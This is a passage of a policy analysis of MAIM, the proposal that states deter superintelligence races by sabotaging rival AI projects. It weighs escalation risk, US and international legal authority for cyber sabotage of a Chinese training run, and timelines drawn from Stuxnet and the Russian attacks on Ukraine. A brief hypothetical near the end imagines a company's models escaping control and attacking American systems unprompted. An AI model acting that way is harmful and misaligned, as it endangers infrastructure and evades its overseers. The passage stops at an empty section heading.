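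Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that, if so, China would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney points out that the later steps affect the earlier ones, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response. The 60% for a successful attack covers everything from hacking to nuclear strikes on data centres, so the chance that hacking alone would cause a six-month delay cannot be higher and is presumably much lower.

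The same RAND critics thought the threat of physical attack was not credible either. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that far fewer targets are essential, because frontier training is concentrated in very large sites and depends on a fragile supply of chips. They are probably right for now. That could change if companies learn to spread training across many smaller sites, which a credible threat of sabotage would give them a reason to do.

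### Would a cyberattack stay below war?

The case for a standing authority depends most on answering the objection that a victim of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney argue that fear of retaliation could deter the would-be saboteur instead of the country racing to build AI. Their example is the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might well prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. The example is awkward for MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If the threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres.

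People who favour cyber sabotage generally expect a milder reaction. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some cyberattacks could severely disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout", since training runs often go wrong by themselves and the victim might not realise it had been attacked. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested in 2026 that cyberattacks on advanced AI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Delaney adds that states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, unlike missile strikes on civilian companies.

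Research on cyber conflict offers them some support. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), gave several reasons why cyber operations seldom lead to escalation. A victim that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may not have access to a suitable target in time. Even if it does, the effects of retaliating are uncertain and often small, and using the access may mean losing a source of intelligence. Retaliating with conventional military force is also unlikely, because few cyberattacks do enough harm to justify it.

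Survey evidence supports this. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that used different means but caused the same harm. Respondents were markedly less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack, so the means of attack seems to affect how people respond, even when the damage is the same.

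Schneider had earlier studied wargames that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, with military officers and government experts as players. In five of the six games, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. Sceptics of escalation often cite this, rightly, as evidence of restraint. But it also suggests that experienced officials thought it was dangerous to begin with a cyberattack in peacetime, which is what sabotaging an AI project would involve.

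Real operations fit the pattern too. After Cyber Command wiped a Revolutionary Guards database in June 2019, Iran denied that any attack had succeeded, and no military reprisal for it is known. Governments can rarely deny that they have been bombed, but one that can deny a cyberattack does not have to explain to its public why it failed to respond.

The main reason for caution in applying this evidence to AI is that most of it comes from attacks that did limited harm to important but not vital interests. Borghard and Lonergan's argument against armed retaliation relies on the typical cyberattack doing little harm. Losing a frontier AI project would be far more damaging to a state that accepted MAIM's premise that the leader in AI may gain lasting power over everyone else. Sabotage mild enough to be safe may not delay such a project for long. Sabotage that ended the project would destroy what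 the state regarded as its best hope of security, and there is very little past evidence about attacks that severe.

The survey is similarly limited because its respondents were ordinary Americans imagining an attack on the United States. Chinese leaders might react differently if they had just discovered that an American operation had ruined a national project and had to judge whether the next one would target their nuclear command systems. The wargames are also about ten years old, and their players were not trying to protect superintelligence.

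The closest historical comparison is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment and became public in 2010. The sabotage did not start a war, even though the nuclear programme mattered greatly to Iran's government. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a model for covert attacks on AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the later American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair, but later events make it less reassuring. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and joined Israel in a war against Iran in February 2026. The early cyber sabotage may have delayed those attacks, but it did not prevent them. Unlike China and Russia, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

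An attack on an AI project could also look more serious than the attacker intended. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve banks or military customers, and an operation that spread to their systems might look like preparation for war. The extent of covert sabotage is also hard to judge, because a victim that finds an intruder in one system has to guess how many others the intruder has entered.

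Secrecy can cause a crisis even when nobody has attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs fail for ordinary reasons, which would give a saboteur cover. But once governments expect sabotage, an ordinary failure may look like an attack. A state that loses several months' work to a software fault could blame its rival and respond on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, and the rival would see that response as an unprovoked attack. Rehman and colleagues feared that mutual scrutiny on this scale would lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage that Mazarr quotes.

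Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state is the aggressor. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, that sabotage would be self-defence, and that international norms will shift to accept this as governments understand the danger. They may be right about the norms, since hardly anyone in the 1930s would have believed that peace could rest on mutual assured destruction. But this view reduces the risk of retaliation only if the racing state shares it, and a government that believes it is only building better software will probably regard the sabotage as the act of war.

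After a single small operation, the victim will still most likely complain, repair the damage and perhaps hack something in return. The danger grows with the operation's success and with how important the victim considers its AI. Both would be highest in the situation where a government would want this authority.

### What governments have said

No government is known to have published a plan, exercise or policy for sabotaging foreign AI projects. Any such plan would almost certainly be secret, as PPD-20's target planning was until the directive leaked, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no plan exists. No official threshold or escalation ladder for such sabotage is publicly known, and no official is known to have claimed the power to act.

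The closest thing to an official American position on superintelligence is a call to build it first. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Hendrycks and colleagues singled it out as the sort of project that would invite sabotage. They wrote that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not sit idle while the United States prepared to dominate it.

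Because American companies have led in frontier AI, most of MAIM's critics imagine China attacking the United States. An American authority to sabotage rival projects would instead matter most if China pulled ahead or was about to. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay presenting the MAIM paper to a general audience, describes such a scenario, with Beijing in the lead and close to AI that could improve itself.

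Stokes wants the American government to prepare for the same case. Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that officials run an exercise to work out when and how they would try to keep China from reaching AGI. Its options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. At an event in September 2026, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. No agency has publicly taken up the suggestion.

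It would be sensible to run an exercise before drafting a standing authority, because it would show officials how little they might know when they had to choose. The recommendation is more cautious than the headlines about bombing data centres implied. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give its owner geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military strength at a tolerable cost. AGI might emerge gradually and unseen. If so, participants in the exercise might well conclude that there was no good moment to intervene.

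US officials have had some warning that American AI projects could be sabotaged too. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study of security at American data centres; the study's authors said that an unredacted copy had circulated inside the Trump White House. Espionage is only the first rung of the MAIM ladder, but a saboteur could also use the access that a spy gains. Iran has already attacked data centres physically, bombing Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

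Little public evidence suggests that either superpower has adopted MAIM's reasoning. Mazarr finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. In May 2026, according to CNAS, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could eventually be used for the discussions of red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja want, though nothing public suggests that sabotage was on the agenda in Beijing.

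Some critics of MAIM would use diplomacy to rule out sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that the United States adopt this as doctrine. Mazarr admits that such promises would not remove the mistrust, so each country would also protect and disperse its AI infrastructure until an attack on it was hardly worth attempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look to resilience to deter conflict over AI. Under MAIM, states would leave their data centres exposed so that the threat of sabotage stays real, whereas these proposals would make sabotage fail. The United States could pursue resilience while keeping a secret authority to attack Chinese projects, but it could not honestly make the promise Mazarr proposes while doing so. If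 China learned of the authority, it would have good reason to doubt later US promises too.

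## Would today's US authorities cover an AI project that has attacked no one?

Suppose American intelligence reports that a Chinese company, backed by its government, is a few weeks from automating AI research. The company has not hacked anyone. It trains its models mostly in China but rents some computing power from a data centre in a third country friendly to the United States. The defense secretary wants Cyber Command to corrupt the training run in a way the company would blame on a software fault.

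The secretary's lawyers would have to work out whether the United States may carry out such an operation at all, and who may approve it. NSPM-13 bears only on the second question. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's note, describes NSPM-13 as delegating powers under Title 10, the part of American law that governs the armed forces. A president can delegate only powers that the president or the department already has, so the lawyers would start with the statutes.

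### Section 394 and the meaning of defence

Section 394 of Title 10, the basic statute on military cyber operations, requires the defense secretary to prepare for such operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them "to defend the United States and its allies". Congress's original 2015 version covered only responses to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power. In 2018 Congress added the broader purpose of defence and kept such responses as an example. The target therefore no longer needs to have hacked anyone, but the operation still has to count as defending the country.

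Congress considered broader wording but did not adopt it. The Senate's 2018 draft, examined in Lawfare's *New Authorities for Military Cyber Operations and Surveillance, Including TMA?*, would have covered defending the "interests of the United States" as well as the country and its allies. It also listed "other emergent national security threats" among the reasons for a secret operation. The AI project would easily fit either phrase, but neither is in the final section. Congress may have cut them for reasons unrelated to scope. The secretary's lawyers could also cite an older provision quoted by Ney, from the defense act for 2012. It affirms that the military may conduct offensive cyber operations, at the president's direction, to defend "our Nation, Allies and interests".

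Section 394 would not be enough by itself, however broadly lawyers read "defend". As Lawfare explained of the earlier version, "appropriately authorized" means that the authority must come from another statute or the president's constitutional powers. Congress wanted to establish that the Pentagon is a proper agency for this work. The current section adds that it should not be read as authorising specific operations.

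### Military activity or covert action?

Section 394 would still help the secretary by keeping the operation out of the rules on covert action. Those rules apply to any part of the government that tries to influence events abroad while hiding American responsibility. Sabotage disguised as a software fault is covert action unless an exception applies. The law exempts "traditional" military activities and activities whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence.

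If neither exception applied, the president would have to approve the sabotage in a written finding, which the government would share with the congressional intelligence committees. Under a standing executive order, the CIA would carry out the sabotage unless the president determined that another agency was more likely to succeed. Congress first required findings in 1974. Chesney explains that a president who has to sign a finding cannot later deny knowing about the operation, so the White House has a reason to screen out bad ideas and let other departments object.

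If the sabotage is treated as covert action, the president can approve it in advance, because presidents use findings to approve whole programmes, but cannot leave the decision to the defense secretary. If it counts as traditional military activity, the secretary can authorise it under section 394 without a finding, provided the president has delegated the necessary power.

Officials argued for years about whether secret cyber operations counted as "traditional military activities". Under a compromise between Congress and the first President Bush, an activity qualified if the armed forces commanded and carried it out, and either hostilities were under way or the president or defense secretary had approved planning for them. Sabotaging the AI company would have been a hard case under that test, because the United States is not fighting China and a training run has only a weak connection to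 a war plan.

In 2018 Congress declared that any "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" counts as traditional military activity. The definition includes operations the government hopes will go unnoticed and operations whose sponsorship it intends to deny. To qualify, an operation must have one of several purposes. One is defending American networks against attacks, which does not fit an AI project that has attacked no one. Another covers operations under a military plan approved in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by the President or the Secretary".

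Chesney reads those last words as a separate, very broad category covering whatever either official directs, which would include sabotaging the AI company. Chesney acknowledges that this reading would make the list of purposes almost pointless, because the definition already requires one of those officials to authorise the operation. On a stricter reading, the operation must still be part of a military plan. The Pentagon could probably write one, so the sabotage would most likely qualify as traditional military activity under either reading, though a cautious president might still sign a finding.

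Officials must choose between the two routes only when they decide to cause an effect. Until then, they can often treat a foothold in the company's network as intelligence gathering, even if they can foresee using it for disruption later. Section 394 also lists "preparation of the environment" among the military's permitted activities, so officials face few obstacles under American law to gaining access early.

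### The laws that permit responses to attacks

Congress came closest to approving cyber operations in advance in section 1642 of the 2019 defense authorization act, the annual law on military policy. *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2018) compared it to a very narrow authorization for the use of military force, the kind of law Congress passes instead of declaring war. The president and the defense secretary must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. They may then authorize Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace".

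This condition concerns China's conduct rather than the company's, so it is easier to meet than it looks. In an explanation included in Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the legislators who negotiated the final text described China, Iran and North Korea as responsible for "systematic cyber attacks". A president could probably make the same finding today.

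The harder requirement is that the action must "disrupt, defeat, and deter such attacks". Corrupting a training run would not stop Chinese intrusions. A lawyer could argue that losing a prized AI project would deter Beijing from further hacking, but the loss would have to be proportionate to the hacking, and the government's real reason for acting would be the AI project. The negotiators wrote about foreign aggression in cyberspace, mainly Russia's attempts to undermine democracy, and did not mention rivals' technology.

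Congress passed a similar provision, section 1511, in the defense act enacted in December 2022. It covers any foreign power, not just the four countries named in section 1642. But it requires a campaign of attacks on the American government or critical infrastructure, and allows only operations to "deter, safeguard, or defend against such attacks", so like section 1642 it would not authorize an operation against an AI company that has attacked no one.

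Neither section makes the sabotage illegal. While Congress was still drafting section 1642, a Lawfare article warned that permission to act against one kind of attacker might imply a ban on acting against others. Such arguments usually rest on the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress's express or implied will. The article recommended a clause to prevent this reading, and the final section includes one that preserves the secretary's other authority to conduct cyber operations. The lawyers would then turn to the Constitution.

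### The president's own power

Ney describes the executive branch's view that the president may use the armed forces to serve "important national interests" without asking Congress, as long as the operation falls short of war in the constitutional sense. Almost any administration would say that preventing a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI was such an interest.

Executive branch lawyers also define war narrowly, looking mainly for prolonged fighting that puts American troops at significant risk. They concluded that neither the 2011 air campaign in Libya nor the 2018 strikes on Syria was a war. Chesney thinks hardly any cyber operation would count as a war by itself under that standard.

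The president's position is weaker under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that sets a 60-day limit on "hostilities" Congress has not authorised. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, argued in 2011 that the US operation in Libya did not count as hostilities because the mission and the military means were limited, and there was almost no risk of American casualties or of escalation. He cautioned that the answer might change if any of these factors were missing. Sabotaging a nuclear-armed state's most important AI project would put no troops in danger but could carry a serious risk of escalation. Chesney notes that a test based on danger to troops becomes less convincing as governments find more ways to coerce each other from a distance.

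No American law specifically protects a foreign AI project. Chesney points out that no statute forbids planting malware, even in another country's power grid. The main anti-hacking law makes no exception for the armed forces, but Ney argues that Congress never meant it to restrict properly authorised military operations abroad, and Chesney agrees.

### Could the defense secretary decide?

A president could therefore probably order the sabotage with a respectable legal argument. The defense secretary is less likely to be able to order it under NSPM-13, because the reported terms cover operations that stay below the use of force and cause no death, destruction or significant economic impact.

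An operation that delayed the company by a few days would probably meet those conditions, but one that ruined a training run of several months might not, even if it damaged no equipment. The run could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars (an illustrative figure), and investors and customers might abandon the company when it failed. Nobody outside government knows whether "destruction" includes destroying data, or which country's economy counts. PPD-20 referred to serious economic impact on the United States. If NSPM-13 uses the same test, a large Chinese loss would not count unless it also seriously affected the US economy.

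If losses in China do count, the delegation is least likely to cover the operations a government would most want to use it for. The United States would be sabotaging the project because of its enormous economic and military importance, so it would find it hard to argue that stopping the project had no significant economic impact. The more an operation delayed the project, the more likely it would be to need the president's approval.

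Harm to other customers of the rented data centre could also take the operation over the threshold. The memorandum's "well-defined authorities" may not cover foreign AI projects at all. The secretary would then have to ask the president to approve even a mild operation, however urgent.

The president could add AI projects to the delegation. Giving the power directly to the head of Cyber Command might be harder, because Congress prohibited the use of funds to modify that commander's authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Whether that prohibition would block a further delegation depends on its exact wording.

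### What international law allows

Governments agree that international law applies to cyber operations, but the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* notes that they still debate how. In the example, the most important questions are whether the sabotage is a use of force, whether self-defence could justify it, whether it unlawfully interferes in China's affairs, and whether it violates any country's sovereignty.

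The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force between states, with an exception for self-defence. According to Ney, Pentagon lawyers ask whether a cyber operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or mine had caused it. Corrupting data normally would not count as force under that test, but wrecking the data centre's equipment might. Chesney notes, however, that the Pentagon has not ruled out treating an attack on data as force if it is strategically significant, such as an attack on the financial system's data. Ney also warns that the targeted state may see an operation differently.

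*Sabotage* (2023) summarises a chapter by Gary Corn, a former Cyber Command lawyer, and Eric Talbot Jensen on a very similar case, cyber operations that could slow China's AI development by interfering with its data. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* agrees with Ney that most cyber operations fall below the use of force, and applies that view even to disruptive ones. Many commentators consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has officially called it one.

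Imminence matters only if the sabotage amounts to a use of force, because a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. The United States does not need to claim self-defence for sabotage below that threshold, so the dispute over what "imminent" means is irrelevant there. If the sabotage does amount to force, the intelligence report is not enough to justify it. The company is weeks from automating research, but nothing in the report suggests that China is weeks from attacking anyone.

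Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for AI dominance is itself an act of war. This may be morally reasonable, but it would greatly stretch the law, because the right of self-defence concerns armed attack, and a state can acquire a powerful new capability without attacking. China could make the same argument about American AI companies.

Sabotage that stays below the use of force could still be unlawful, because international law also forbids coercive intervention in another state's core functions, such as its choice of political or economic system. States agree on some examples, including tampering with election results, but not on how far the rule extends. A company's training run is not obviously a core function of the state. The case for calling the sabotage unlawful intervention is stronger if AI is central to China's economic plans and the sabotage is meant to make Beijing abandon them.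 A disguised fault might look less coercive than an open threat, since Beijing would not know that anyone was pressing it to change course. China could reply that secretly taking away a state's choice is also coercive.

States disagree more openly about sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that it is a general principle and that a cyber operation does not break the law merely by infringing it. In 2019, France and the Netherlands treated sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate. The Pentagon's position is closer to Britain's but less firm. Ney found too little consistent state practice to establish a general ban on operations that involve neither force nor intervention, but said Pentagon lawyers still take sovereignty into account. They also consider how closely an operation resembles spying, which the United States considers lawful in itself. Breaking in to read the company's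 files would closely resemble spying, but ruining its model would not.

The third country would have the simplest complaint. It has not built the AI or threatened anyone, and under the French or Dutch view, an American operation that damaged computers on its territory could violate its sovereignty. Its consent would remove that problem for the part of the operation on its territory, but it might refuse.

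The United States could not excuse the operation as a countermeasure either. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaching international law. Building AI breaches no general rule of international law, so the United States would have no breach to respond to.

### The arguments for and against coverage

Supporters of the sabotage would first point out that in 2018 Congress stopped tying section 394 to malicious cyber activity. The section now affirms operations outside any conflict, including for the "deterrence of hostilities", and Congress preserved the secretary's other powers when it passed section 1642. Supporters would also argue that a country may defend itself before an enemy is ready to strike. If automated research might soon produce weapons that neutralise the American nuclear deterrent, the last safe moment to act could come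 before anything resembling an attack. They would conclude that Congress has recognised the military's role and that the Constitution gives the president the decision.

Opponents would point out that sections 1642 and 1511 both describe hostile cyber activity, as does a general cyber policy that Congress enacted in 2018. That policy calls for offensive cyber capabilities to deter and respond to attacks, including those that imperil "a vital interest of the United States", but the threat must still be a malicious cyber activity.

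In 2023 Congress passed a separate law authorising the military to conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the border, even though these groups were not hackers. Opponents of a broad reading of "defend" could argue that Congress would not have needed this law if the word already covered any serious danger. Supporters could answer that the law is written to operate in accordance with section 394, which suggests that section 394 can reach targets who have hacked no one.

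In the 2026 defense act, Congress told the National Security Agency to produce guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The Congressional Research Service's summary of selected provisions lists nothing about sabotaging foreign AI and no change to section 394.

Opponents are probably right that Congress has not approved operations against an AI project that has attacked no one. Building AI is a lawful activity that American companies also pursue, and if the military may "defend" against it, it is hard to see what the word would exclude. But supporters are more likely to be right that a president's lawyers would allow such an operation. Those lawyers already read presidential power broadly, and a Chinese company would have little chance of getting an American court to disagree. The president could therefore probably order the operation under a contested theory of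 defence, but nobody could fairly say Congress had authorised it in advance.

### If the project's models were used in attacks

In an otherwise identical case, Chinese state hackers are using the company's models to break into American hospitals and power companies, and are running some of the attacks from the rented machines.

| Test | The company has attacked no one | State hackers use its models in attacks |
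|---|---|---|
| Section 394 | Only on a broad reading of "defend" | Yes, as a response to malicious cyber activity |
| Traditional military activity | Probably, if the president or secretary directs it | Yes, as defence against attacks |
| Sections 1642 and 1511 | No | Yes, against the attacks |
| NSPM-13, as reported | Only for mild effects, if AI projects are covered at all | More likely, but with the same limits on harm |
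| Countermeasures | No | Possibly, if China has broken international law |
| Self-defence | No | Only if the hacking amounts to an armed attack |
| Third country's sovereignty | Disputed | Still disputed |

Section 1642 permits action in "foreign cyberspace" generally, so it would cover machines rented in a third country as well as those in China. The third country would still have its own rights, because a countermeasure against China does not excuse a breach of US obligations to another country.

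The changed facts would give the United States much stronger authority to stop the attacks, but only a little more to stop the research. Cyber Command could cut the hackers off from the models or disable the machines they were using. Training the next model is a separate activity, and ruining it would not obviously be a proportionate response to the attacks. But the same data centre might run both the attacks and the training. A government that wanted to stop the training could then choose an operation that stopped both, and give the attacks as its reason. That justification would be weaker if the hackers had their own copies of the model, since shutting down the company's computers would not stop the attacks.

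Section 1642 would not apply if the attackers were an independent criminal gang, because China would not be conducting the campaign. The White House memorandum of August 2026 might allow an operation against the gang, but it would not clearly cover a company that only sold the gang access to a model.

Today's authorities fit worst if the company loses control of its AI and the models attack American systems without anyone's instructions. No country would be conducting a campaign of attacks, so neither section 1642 nor section 1511 would clearly apply. The president would have to rely on the constitutional power to defend the country, which Ney notes the Supreme Court has long recognised. That power would probably cover an operation against the computers running the attacks, wherever they were.

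## Could a cyber operation halt an AI project within weeks?

Even with a sound legal argument, a president could not stop a foreign training run on the day of the decision. A government must complete four stages between the first warning and the failure of the project's computers. First, intelligence officers work out what the project is doing and where. Second, someone with the necessary authority approves an operation. Third, a cyber unit gains access to the relevant systems. Fourth, the unit fits its tools to the target, tests them and checks what else they might damage.

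Delegation and standing approval shorten only the approval stage. A cyber operation could plausibly interrupt an AI project within weeks if the unit conducting it already had good access to the right systems. Without that access, it would probably take many months. In either case, the project might soon resume.

### Where the time goes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose intelligence takes 5 days and preparation takes 7. Approval takes 30 days under the ordinary process, or 2 days under delegated authority. Cyber Command either already has access or needs 270 days to get it.

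| Case (invented numbers, in days) | Intelligence | Approval | Access | Preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access in hand, ordinary approval | 5 | 30 | 0 | 7 | 42 |
| Access in hand, delegated approval | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| No access, ordinary approval | 5 | 30 | 270 | 7 | 312 |
| No access, delegated approval | 5 | 2 | 270 | 7 | 284 |

Delegation saves 28 days whether or not Cyber Command already has access to the target. If it has access, the operation can come two weeks after the alarm instead of six, which could decide whether it happens in time. If it doesn't, the saving is 9% of the total, and the operation still comes more than nine months after the alarm.

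The totals in the table apply if each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Cyber Command might instead have permission to start breaking in while officials were still deciding whether to cause any damage. Then only the longer of the two stages, approval or access, would count toward the total. If access took 270 days, the total would be 282 days whether approval took 30 days or 2, so delegation would save no time. If access took 20 days, delegation would cut the total from 42 days to 32.

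Real approval times have ranged from eight weeks for the 2016 operation against the Islamic State to hours for the 2019 strike on Iran. A president who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would probably not take 30 days, so delegation would save less time. Allowing five days for intelligence is probably optimistic, since Arnold doubts that either superpower could tell how close the other was to superintelligence.

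### What Stuxnet took, and what it achieved

Nine months is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to gain access to a well-defended target. *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of why cyber operations so often disappoint, cites forensic evidence that the Stuxnet worm took about five years to develop. Its designers needed detailed knowledge of an industrial process. They also had to reach control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that had no internet connection, so the worm probably travelled on a removable drive that a worker unknowingly carried in, and that step alone could have taken months.

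The best public measurements of Stuxnet's damage come from inspection reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used these reports to show that the number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them around the end of that year. Officials close to the agency said that up to a tenth of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year, so Stuxnet may have caused roughly a year's worth of breakages in a few months.

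Iran's output of enriched uranium nevertheless rose significantly over the same months and stayed higher afterwards. Albright and colleagues note that output was still far below what the centrifuges should have produced, so the worm may have limited it. In an update two months later, which Dawn quoted, they concluded that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare machines, but had not slowed the growth of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium. The Cato Institute puts the stockpile at 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013.

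Some analysts doubt that Stuxnet achieved even that much. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and thinks the worm may on balance have helped Iran. Nobody knows how fast Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium would have grown without it. The designers seem to have chosen stealth over destruction, since the worm attacked in short bursts about a month apart and hid the changes from the plant's operators. It did not wreck the plant, but if the designers wanted only a modest setback that nobody could explain, they may have succeeded for a while.

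Slow, hidden sabotage suited a nuclear project that would take many years. A government worried about an AI project that might finish within weeks would have to do more damage in much less time.

### The power cuts in Ukraine

Maschmeyer also examined five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using leaked documents, forensic reports and interviews with Ukrainian experts. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence.

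In May 2014 Sandworm began sending emails with malicious attachments to staff at Ukrainian energy companies. Somebody opened one, which let the hackers into the companies' office computers. They needed another five months to find a way into the systems that controlled the power supply, and fourteen more to learn how to operate them. In December 2015 they cut off power to about 230,000 people. Engineers switched to manual control and restored it within six hours.

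A year later Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with more advanced malware, which in theory could have caused lasting physical damage. But the hackers had misunderstood how the equipment read network addresses, so part of the attack failed. The operators had learned from the previous year and restored power in 75 minutes.

| Operation | Time from start to effect | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
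| Stuxnet, Iran | About five years | About 1,000 centrifuges broke | Iran replaced them, and enrichment continued |
| Election commission, 2014 | Two to three months | Computers failed days before the vote | Restored from backups within about 20 hours |
| Western Ukraine's power, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Six hours |
| Kyiv's power, 2016 | 31 months, including the earlier 19 | Part of the city lost power | 75 minutes |
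| NotPetya, 2017 | Six months | Destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone | Victims could not recover the data |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | Twelve months | Locked data at about 200 targets | Reversible by design |

These figures show how long the hackers took, which may be longer than they needed. Sandworm may have waited for a politically useful date, and a government in a hurry could assign more people. The second power cut came only a year after the first because the group already knew much about power grids. A unit that had spent years inside AI companies would likewise have an advantage when it targeted another.

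The quick recoveries may also be a poor guide to AI. Workers at Ukraine's Soviet-era plants could bypass the computers and operate switches by hand, but a data centre has no manual way to train a model. It can, however, restore software and data from copies, as Ukraine's election commission did.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, because more of one tends to mean less of the other two. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it hits. Control covers both the victim's system and what happens when the hackers interfere with it.

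Hackers must trade off speed, the size of the effect and control over it because they use someone else's system and have to keep their presence secret. If they hurry, they have less time to learn how the system works, so they make mistakes. A bigger effect requires wider access, which gives the victim more chances to notice them. Keeping the effect within bounds takes careful study and often means attacking fewer machines.

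The Ukrainian operations broadly fit this pattern. The hackers who attacked the election commission worked fast and overlooked its backups. Sandworm built NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data, in six months and spread it through updates to a popular accounting program. The worm may have cut Ukraine's national income by about 0.5% that year. But it spread to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. The group reused much of the same code for BadRabbit with tighter controls, but this took twice as long and achieved very little.

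Five operations by one country are a small sample. But Russia was a leading cyber power attacking a weaker neighbour whose language and equipment it knew well, so the conditions were favourable. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that cyber operations in armed conflicts affected the battlefield only when the attacker greatly outmatched the victim. The United States does not outmatch China in that way.

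The trade-off would make it hard for a rapid operation against an AI project to succeed within the limits on harm reported for NSPM-13. A hurried operation powerful enough to ruin a large training run would also be the hardest to control and might spread to the data centre's other customers, while one mild enough to stay within the limits would probably achieve little. Replying to critics, Maschmeyer (2022) wrote that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

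Timothy Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer with more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations, blames the trade-off on the way the force is organised. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026), Neslony accepts that it describes how Cyber Command has worked. But most of the command's roughly 6,200 people can only use tools that others have built. A few dozen can write and adapt tools during an operation, and Neslony says they consistently manage speed, intensity and control together. The paper proposes turning their methods into automated tools that everyone can use, and approving more operations in advance. Neslony thinks the force should be able to act within 30 minutes.

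This is the best argument from inside the force for standing authority, and Neslony is probably right that organisation explains some of the delay. But the 30-minute standard comes from cases such as finding a kidnapped aid worker before her captors moved her. Neslony also expects high-end effects against "hardened targets", such as Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts, to take months or years to develop. A frontier AI project that expected sabotage would be a hardened target.

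### Breaking in before the alarm

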